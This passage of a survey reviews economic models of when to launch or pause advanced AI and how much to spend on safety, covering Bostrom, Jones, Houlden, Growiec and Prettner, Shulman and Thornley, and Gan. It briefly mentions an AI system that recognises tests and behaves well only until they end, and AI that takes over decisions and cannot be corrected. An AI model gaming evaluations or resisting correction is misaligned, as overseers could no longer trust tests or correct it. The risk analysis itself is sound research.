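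When tests can measure the system's risk during the pause, the best plan is to let the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year in the meantime. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years and the average risk at launch is 15.1 percent. With tests, the average pause is 3.0 years and the risk at launch is 11.5 percent. A system that enters Phase 2 with a 1 percent risk launches after about five months on average, and one with a 99 percent risk after 5.6 years.

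Tests can also shorten a pause. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, they cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People gain overall because they no longer wait years for systems that were probably safe from the start. The gain in expected value is small in all eight scenarios, at most 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests being few and weak.

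He adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers change their plans in response to the results and the tests measure the danger that matters. A system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over might pass every time, even if the true risk were 95 percent. A policy of launching early after repeated passes would then be worse than a fixed pause.

### How fast safety work lowers the risk

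Bostrom chose rates of safety progress from zero to 99 percent a year to see what would follow. He has no measurements behind them, and he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. But the answers are sensitive to the rate. With no discounting and equal quality of life, if the initial risk is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if progress exceeds about 9.2 percent a year. If the initial risk is 10 percent, the threshold is nearly 20 percent a year. Nobody can currently measure the chance that a future system kills everyone, so nobody can tell whether it is falling by 9 percent a year or 10.

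The model also assumes that safety work can eventually remove all of the risk. Suppose instead that half of a 20 percent risk comes from problems that more research can't solve, such as a rival's sabotage or a flaw nobody thinks to look for. Progress of 10 percent a year on the other half lowers the total risk by only about one percentage point a year, which is less than the break-even reduction of 1.9 points at that level of risk. People alive today should then launch at once, even though more research could have removed half the risk.

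Time alone doesn't make a launch safer. If developers spend a pause building more powerful systems, they could end up launching something more dangerous than what they held back. The model's falling risk curve describes a pause in which capabilities stand still and researchers have access to the relevant systems. Anyone proposing a particular pause needs to explain why it would meet both conditions.

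### Deaths during the wait

The assumption about death rates matters at least as much and is easier to check. The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year of the wait, but the true figure is about 0.75 percent.

Using a death rate of 0.75 percent in the break-even condition lowers the required risk reduction at a 10 percent risk from 2.2 percentage points to 0.6. At a 20 percent risk, with 10 percent safety progress a year, this correction alone lengthens the best wait for people now alive from eight months to about 11 years, if the death rate stays constant. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because these people will die at a higher rate as they age.

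Better medicine would lower the death rate further. Even if the rate started at Bostrom's 2.5 percent, halving it would lengthen the wait in the same example from eight months to 6.6 years. In his more extreme case, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then involve fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

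The earlier complaint that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough applies here too. A commenter on his LessWrong post pointed out that he models safety progress in detail but gives medicine only a short discussion and some extra calculations. The objection is fair, since the main results assume that the death rate stays at its current level until the launch.

Other commenters raised brain preservation. If a future superintelligence could revive people whose brains had been preserved, they would lose less by dying during the wait, and a longer pause would be better for them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain for revival. But hardly anyone uses them, so for now they do little to reduce what the population as a whole would lose by waiting.

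The death rate could also rise. Systems just short of AGI might help people make new bioweapons or set off a major war. Bostrom considers a sudden rise more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need trials and take years to reach most of the world. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, the best pause for an initial risk of 20 percent would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

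### How a pause can backfire

All these models assume that someone can choose the launch date. Real pauses come from companies, laws or treaties, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

One risk is that a pause that comes too early will look pointless and make people less willing to stop when it would help. Later warnings also lose credibility if campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows.

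A pause may also fail to stop AI development, which could move underground or to less careful countries. Signatories to a treaty could cheat or accuse one another of cheating. An exemption for national security would push work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and a greater danger of AI-assisted coups. Badly written rules could replace safety work with paperwork.

Even a pause that holds has risks. It could cause a recession and make politics more of a fight over limited resources. It leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to other threats that better AI might have reduced. Bostrom also includes three risks that critics of his 2003 argument raise: surveillance, a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause, and a slide into a permanent ban.

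He suggests two ways the slide could happen without anyone wanting a permanent ban. People might keep postponing, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group of leaders would have good personal reasons to wait a few decades and would then hand the decision to another group with the same reasons.

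The campaign could do damage before any pause begins. It might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify their rivalry, radicalise some supporters, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety work as a compromise.

One commenter called most of Bostrom's list strawmen, arguing that several items describe a pause that fails, which is no objection to one that works. The commenter added that the economy managed without AGI before, and that controlling large data centres is currently no harder than controlling nuclear material. The point about the economy is strong if a pause applies only to new frontier systems. The point about failed pauses is weaker, because people who campaign for a pause can't guarantee that it will work. Still,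 Bostrom attaches no probabilities to the items, so the list can't show that a pause would be harmful on balance.

The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most favourable to the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and being extended for too long. A worldwide ban with inspections would leave fewer places for reckless development, but also nowhere for careful development to continue. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

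These side effects matter less the more the pause would achieve. In the undiscounted example with a 20 percent starting risk, the ideal eight-month wait adds only about ten months to an expected lifespan of 1,120 years, and a side effect that raised the launch risk by 0.06 percentage points would cancel the gain. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the ideal wait adds about 210 years, and a side effect would have to raise the risk by about 19 percentage points to cancel the gain.

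The result also depends on the assumed death rate. If 0.75 percent of people die during a one-year pause that cuts the risk from 20 to 18 percent, people gain about 20 years of life on average, counting those who die during the pause. The pause would then be a mistake for people alive today only if a side effect added more than about 1.5 percentage points to the launch risk.

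## Economic models of AI growth against extinction risk

In his timing model, Bostrom counts years of life and treats any other benefit of AI as an improvement in the quality of those years. Economists usually start from income instead. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), contains two models. In both, a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who adds up people's welfare, chooses the option with the highest expected total.

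### How long to run the AI

In the first model, consumption per person grows at a rate g for as long as the AI runs, and each year of running it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner decides on a number of years, T, and then switches the AI off for good. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the risk and all the growth arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or N people enjoy the higher consumption forever. Expected welfare is

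e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where c₀ is consumption today, u is the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption, and ρ is the discount rate. Being dead counts as zero. N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

u(c)/(u′(c)c) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, the planner should never switch it on when the annual risk is above about 1.7 percent. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the planner should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

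### Why curvature matters so much

How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ, which Bostrom applied to years of life. With today's consumption set to 1, two of the functions that Jones uses give these levels of welfare:

| | Today's consumption | Twice as much | Ten times | A thousand times | Unlimited |
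|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1: u = 6 + ln c | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 12.9 | Unlimited |
| γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.999 | 7 |

When γ is 1, welfare keeps rising with consumption, but more and more slowly. When γ is 2, welfare cannot exceed 7, and people today are already at six-sevenths of that limit.

The planner's choice depends heavily on this difference. With an annual risk of 1 percent and γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Barnett's one-in-three threshold in his case against delay appears to come from this result. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the planner never runs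 the AI in any of the three cases. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

Rich and poor people would also disagree about the gamble. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most about 0.8 percent.

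### Longer lives

The second model lets people be born and die. If b is the birth rate and m the death rate, welfare adds up to

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) N₀e^((b−m)t) u(c₀e^(gt)) dt.

AI now brings a single risk of extinction at the moment of launch, and the planner compares launching with never launching. The highest tolerable risk is 1 − U₀/U_AI, where U₀ is welfare without AI and U_AI is welfare if the launch succeeds. Jones assumes that without AI the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He sets ρ − b at 1 percent. The tolerable risks are:

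| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth for everyone from the day of the launch justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent. If there were no economic growth without AI, the acceptable risk would be one-seventh, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth halves that figure because it would take people towards the same ceiling without AI, only later.

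A lower death rate raises the tolerable extinction risk far more than extra consumption does, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. With 10 percent growth, doubling life expectancy to 200 years raises the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent, and even the most cautious planner in the table would accept a one-in-four chance of extinction for that doubling.

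Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he says that waiting may be best. Extending his equations to include a delay, with γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a halved death rate, shows that a planner facing a 10 percent risk gains from waiting one year if that lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. So a one-year pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 9 percent is worthwhile, even though launching at 10 percent would be far better than never launching.

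### Where population ethics enters

Births and time preference enter the second model only through the combined rate ρ − b + m, and Jones assumes that ρ − b is 1 percent. A planner who counts only people alive today would set b to zero and reach that figure with a pure time preference of 1 percent. A planner who holds the total view and expects a birth rate of 1 percent would reach it with a pure time preference of 2 percent. The table above therefore applies under both moral views, despite how different they are.

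The total view and the view that counts only the living differ when AI changes the number of births. On the total view, raising the annual birth rate by half a percentage point is worth exactly as much as lowering the death rate by the same amount, and either would raise the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. On the other view, the extra births are worth nothing.

Suppose instead that people who live to 200 have fewer children per year of life, so that the population stays on the path it would have followed anyway. The gain from longer lives is unchanged for the planner who counts only the living, but it disappears on the total view because the same number of people are alive at every date. The tolerable risk on the total view then drops back to 4.9 percent.

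Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent to give the future more weight. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the tolerable extinction risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as longtermists would expect, and it approaches zero as the combined rate does. Surprisingly, if AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent.

Longtermism thus seems to recommend taking a very large risk, but the model assumes a fixed birth rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. Jones argues that the fixed birth rate isn't important, because with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would still double the population and justify a risk of up to 50 percent. That is much less than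 91 percent, and it also assumes that births don't fall.

A planner who counts only people now alive has a stronger reason to accept extinction risk from AI. With no time preference, γ = 2 and infinite consumption, halving the death rate, which doubles lifespan, justifies a 52 percent risk. Bostrom's simplest formula, which ignores income, gives 50 percent for the same gain in lifespan.

### Growth without AI and time for safety work

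Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, changes two assumptions in the first model. The original planner chooses between growth from AI and no growth. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. When the utility function's γ is very close to 1, AI growth is 10 percent and the annual risk is 1 percent, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts falls from about 31 to 14 percent. In another of his cases, the planner no longer uses AI at all.

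The second change allows a pause for safety work. In these cases AI brings growth of 30 percent, and the annual risk of running it starts at 1 percent. Houlden first tries a six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on the discount rate and the curvature, the discounted value of the future rises by up to 3.27 percent or falls by around 0.4 percent. It can fall because the pause postpones the growth.

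He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. His original table suggested that pausing was rarely worthwhile, especially with strongly curved utility. In August 2025 he added a note that the code behind this table was wrong because it returned the best answer near its starting point, even when there were better ones further away. With the corrected code, some pause is best in more cases, apparently those with higher curvature.

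A direct solution of his equations supports the correction. With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years, by which time the annual risk is about 0.25 percent. The planner then runs the AI for six years instead of two and a half, with a total risk of 1.5 percent instead of 2.4 percent. Welfare rises by only about 1 percent, because a planner this cautious would have used the AI briefly even without a pause.

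The note doesn't withdraw Houlden's claim that a six-month pause lowers welfare whenever utility is strongly curved. The same equations cast doubt on that claim, because with these values the pause produces a very small gain.

### A much lower tolerance for risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. "P(doom)" is the probability that it leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They divide this into four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the main decisions (p₂), its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), or they begin well but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The last failure is called non-corrigibility. Then

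p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each step has a probability of one-half, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

AI could take over peacefully if people hand it decisions because it decides faster and better. Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year under human control with up to 40 percent after a takeover. In the good scenario, "cornucopia", the AI permanently pursues human welfare. In the bad ones, it might ignore people, or pursue a version of their welfare that leaves out something they need, such as fresh water. It might also count something lethal as a benefit, let the side effects of growth build up, or stop working after people depend on it.

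The paper's θ is the same measure of curvature as γ. With a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after a takeover, the planner would accept the following:

| Curvature | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest tolerable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
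| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic. (One passage of the paper gives the tolerable risk at that value as 0.0028 percent, a slip for the 0.0028 in its results.)

The figures of 0.28 percent and 196 years are two forms of the same answer. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after the 196th year makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of a steady future. The planner therefore treats certain extinction in 196 years as no worse than a 0.28 percent chance of extinction today, and anyone who rejects pure time preference must reject this.

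The planner also tolerates little risk in the other bad scenarios. If there is a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner accepts at most a 1.2 percent chance that a non-corrigible AI kills everyone 50 years later. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never launches. If it rises towards a limit, the planner launches only if that limit is below about one in 11,000 a year.

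### Why the two models disagree

The ceiling on utility explains only part of this caution. At a curvature of 1.5, the formula in Growiec and Prettner is

u(C) = 2(1 − 1/√C),

which can never exceed 2. C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and welfare is zero at C = 1. Their results imply that they set today's C at about 47,000. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would then be one dollar a year.

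At that level, welfare is already 1.99 out of a possible 2. Unlimited wealth could raise it by less than half a percent, so no amount of growth could justify an extinction risk of even half a percent. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, compared with six years of consumption in Jones.

Suppose instead that today's consumption is 16 times the minimum. A year of life is then worth six years of consumption, and the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, with the same curvature, growth and discount rate. Surveys and studies of how people trade money against danger don't give an exact value for a year of life, but their estimates are far below $20 million. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk a cautious society should accept. The 45 percent figure for a curvature of 1 is less affected, since a year of life is worth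 about 11 years of consumption in that case.

Growiec and Prettner also say little about longer lives. They treat the benefit as a lower background risk of human extinction, not as fewer ordinary deaths, and they say this background risk is far smaller than the risk from misaligned AI. But their 3 percent discount rate could include a 1 percent death rate if the planner counts only the living. Halving that death rate would then raise the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent, even with their value of life.

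### Patience can favour either side

Growiec and Prettner write that more patient planners tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results show this consistently only when the curvature is 1 or less. With a curvature of 1 and growth of 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the tolerable risk from 45 to 88 percent. With a curvature of 1.5, lowering the rate from 5 to 3 percent slightly raises the tolerable risk in most of their growth scenarios, but lowering it further to 0.2 percent cuts the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent.

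How much a patient planner values faster growth from AI depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If it does, people will eventually get close to the ceiling with or without AI, so AI only makes the gain arrive sooner, which matters little to a patient planner. Without a ceiling, the faster-growing economy's lead grows every year, and that lead matters more to a planner who gives more weight to distant years.

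Without discounting, a future that goes on forever has infinite value and one that ends has finite value. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner should reject any path that makes extinction certain, however late it comes. This comparison can't settle whether to take a gamble that humanity might survive, because taking it and refusing it both have infinite expected value. As the discount rate approaches zero, the tolerable risk in their model approaches zero for a curvature of 1.5 and 94 percent for a curvature of 1. A longtermist who rejects pure time preference could therefore accept almost no risk or a very high one, depending on the curvature.

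### The price of avoiding extinction

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make cornucopia certain. They report figures only for a curvature of 1, because at higher curvatures the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption. At a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption. Removing both a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a 1 percent risk of non-corrigibility that would cause extinction after 50 years is worth 25 percent.

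These prices are less extreme than they sound. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing 87.5 percent of it sets people back by about seven years. They would be very poor at first, but after those seven years they would be as rich as they are today, and soon far richer.

The paper compares these prices with spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and concludes that society spends far too little. That conclusion is plausible even if the true willingness to pay is a hundredth of the estimate. But the amount people would pay to eliminate the risk doesn't show how much to spend on research that might remove only a little of it. Jones took up that question in later work.

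### Which assumptions are moral

The rate of pure time preference and the decision to count people who would not otherwise exist are moral choices. The death rate, economic growth and the value people place on a year of life are matters of fact, although nobody can measure in advance how AI would affect the death rate or growth.

Curvature is harder to classify. Economists estimate it from how people save, work and take risks with money, but using that estimate to decide how much extinction risk everyone should bear is a moral judgment. The planner, as in Bostrom's go/no-go model, treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than 10 percent of people dying. Jones notes that many people disagree. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to gamble.

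Whether utility has a ceiling is partly a factual question, but nobody has lived at the incomes where a ceiling would matter. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's objection that the ceiling may rise as people invent new things to buy. For example, nobody could have bought modern medicine a thousand years ago, even with unlimited wealth. If AI also raised the ceiling, the tolerable risks calculated for γ = 2 and γ = 3 would be too low.

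The table shows how each assumption changes the highest tolerable risk of extinction at launch. Unless a cell gives another value, curvature is 2 in Jones's model and 1.5 in Growiec and Prettner's. Several entries are calculations from the models' formulas.

| Change | Jones | Growiec and Prettner | Moral or measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower discount rate | With infinite consumption, falls from 7.1% to 3.1%; if AI also halves the death rate, rises from 30% to 91% | From 3% to 0.2% a year: falls from 0.28% to 0.08%; with curvature 1, rises from 45% to 88% | Moral, as far as it reflects pure time preference |
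| Higher curvature | From 1.01 to 2: falls from 35% to 4.9% | From 1 to 1.5: falls from 45% to 0.28% | Measurable for individuals; moral when applied to extinction |
| A ceiling on utility | With infinite consumption, falls from any risk short of certainty to 7.1% | Keeps the tolerable risk below 0.5%, however fast the growth | Partly factual, but beyond present evidence |
| AI halves the death rate | Rises from 4.9% to 29% | Rises from 0.28% to about 17% if only the living count | Measurable; on the total view, the effect depends on births |
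| Faster population growth | Half a point more a year because of AI: rises from 4.9% to 29% on the total view; no change if only the living count | Two points more a year with or without AI: falls from 0.28% to 0.22% on the total view | Growth is measurable; whether extra people count is moral |
| A year of life worth 430 years of consumption instead of 6 | With infinite consumption, falls from 7.1% to 0.1% | Falls from about 16% to 0.28% | Measurable |
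| Normal growth without AI, instead of none | With infinite consumption, falls from 14% to 7.1% | Falls from 0.38% to 0.28% | Measurable |

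## What people alive today would pay for AI safety

A society that builds advanced AI, or can't stop others from building it, still has to decide how much to spend on making it safe. Even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to want this spending, since a catastrophe would kill them. Economists can roughly estimate how much the spending is worth to these people by using the value of a statistical life, which governments already use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost.

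### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is based on small changes in risk and isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. Researchers estimate it from surveys, the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and spending on safety products such as smoke alarms and bike helmets.

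The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (2025) gives the US health department's central figure as $13.6 million. So $10 million is a slightly low round number for Americans. The figure is lower in poorer countries because people there have less money to spend on safety, which doesn't mean their lives matter less.

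If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 6 percent of income each year.

The figure may not apply to AI risk. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger than the risks researchers usually ask about, and each further dollar is harder to give up as people spend more of their income, so they might pay well under $100,000. The figure also comes from choices that mostly affect one household. A helmet protects its buyer, but everyone on Earth shares the benefit of AI safety, so each person has little reason to pay unless others do too. On the other hand, the price of a helmet doesn't measure what people would pay to keep their children and friends from dying with them.

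### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given, whereas his earlier paper asked whether to launch it at all. Society has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. After ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or doesn't. Society chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

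where u is welfare from consumption, V is the value of the survivors' remaining lives and β is a discount factor. Safety spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones starts with a risk of 1 percent, half of it removable. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. All of these values are assumptions, and he varies them widely.

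Jones finds that if a life is worth $10 million and society gives no weight to future generations, it should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He then adds one future generation as large as the present population and counts each of its members' lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This raises the best share of GDP to spend to 29.5 percent.

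Jones also runs ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averages 8.1 percent if only living people count and 18.4 percent if the future generation counts too. The best share is zero in a third of the runs that count only living people and in 15 percent of the runs that include the future generation. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety, because the risk is tiny, or because spending can remove hardly any of it or works very slowly.

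However, these shares are higher than the model's assumptions justify. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 a person at the US average of $56,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error appears to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

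Correcting this has the same effect on the living-only results as dividing the risk by ten. With ten years of costs counted in full, the same equations give these shares of GDP:

| Extinction risk without spending | Only living people count | One future generation counts too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 22% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

If only living people count, the best amount to spend on AI safety is zero unless the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones writes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. For people alive today, that much spending is now justified only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than in his baseline.

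Both are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. But *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and doesn't examine what incentives it would have. If such a superintelligence often had reasons to leave people alone, the starting risk would be lower.

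In a later set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls a smaller budget of $100 billion, a third of a percent of US GDP, "easy to justify". That is about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the money is worth spending if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least one in 33,000.

### What funders spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main private funders of AI safety work, with figures that are often best guesses. They add up to roughly $550 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total would come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The total counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and leaves out what governments and AI companies spend themselves.

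The $1.8 billion is already far more than the total a few years ago. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide for 2024. But $1.8 billion is still less than a fiftieth of the $100 billion in Jones's slides, and comes to about $5 per American.

One reason for the gap is that AI companies don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety.

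### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to a package of US policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that one of these three threats causes a global catastrophe at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. On these estimates, each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

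The package includes better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
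2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 deaths on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious numbers. With the risk reduction they think more likely (0.5 percentage points), a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

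The result applies to the whole package, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of its cost. On the same cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans would cover that $10 billion if spending it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 50,000.

### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments to fund whatever passes this kind of test, and should not ask for more on longtermist grounds alone. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should accept enormous costs today for even tiny reductions in risk, and might cut pensions and medical care to pay for those reductions. Most voters would reject such a policy, so no democracy could keep it for long.

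They also think it would achieve little extra. The best ways to reduce existential risk already pass the ordinary test, and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

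One remaining difference concerns spending that helps future generations but hardly anyone alive now. The main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save too few living people to pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons, as the US Justice Department did when it considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

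Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. A commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues against Habryka. In that survey, only 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50 percent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

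The claim that a longtermist policy would reduce risk only slightly more than a policy based on what people alive today would pay is a judgement about diminishing returns, which nobody has measured. On the total view, even a slight difference could matter a great deal. The argument from democracy is stronger, because a policy stops protecting people once voters abandon it.

### Why spending and delay come apart

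None of these calculations shows that people alive today would gain from a pause. Spending 1 percent of US GDP for a year costs about $850 a person. At a value of $10 million per life, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 10 percent and today's death rate, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile, or about 70 times as much.

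People give up some consumption to pay for safety, but some of them lose their lives to a delay if a successful launch would have saved them. This difference matters more if people who survive the launch would live for centuries. Protecting them is then worth far more money, so even a very small reduction in risk justifies the spending. But the people who die during a delay lose those same centuries, so the reduction needed to justify a delay hardly changes.

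Shulman and Thornley make a similar distinction. They list slowing down dangerous technologies among the policies that would burden the present generation, partly because people might miss out on cures for diseases. Someone who holds the total view and someone who counts only people alive today can therefore agree on a much larger safety budget but still disagree about a pause.

Safety spending can itself cause delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between developing stronger systems, safety research and serving customers. Moving computing power to safety research delays new AI capabilities if it comes from development, but not if it comes from customers. In one scenario, the company reaches its most advanced system in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Shifting computing power from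 customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent.

These percentages follow from assumptions about how well safety research works, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. But in the main scenario, the customer-funded plan comes within one percentage point of the best plan tested that also slows development. Gan measures the harm from delay in lost services. Counting deaths from disease and ageing as well would give people alive today another reason to take the computing power from customers.

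### Whether money lowers the risk

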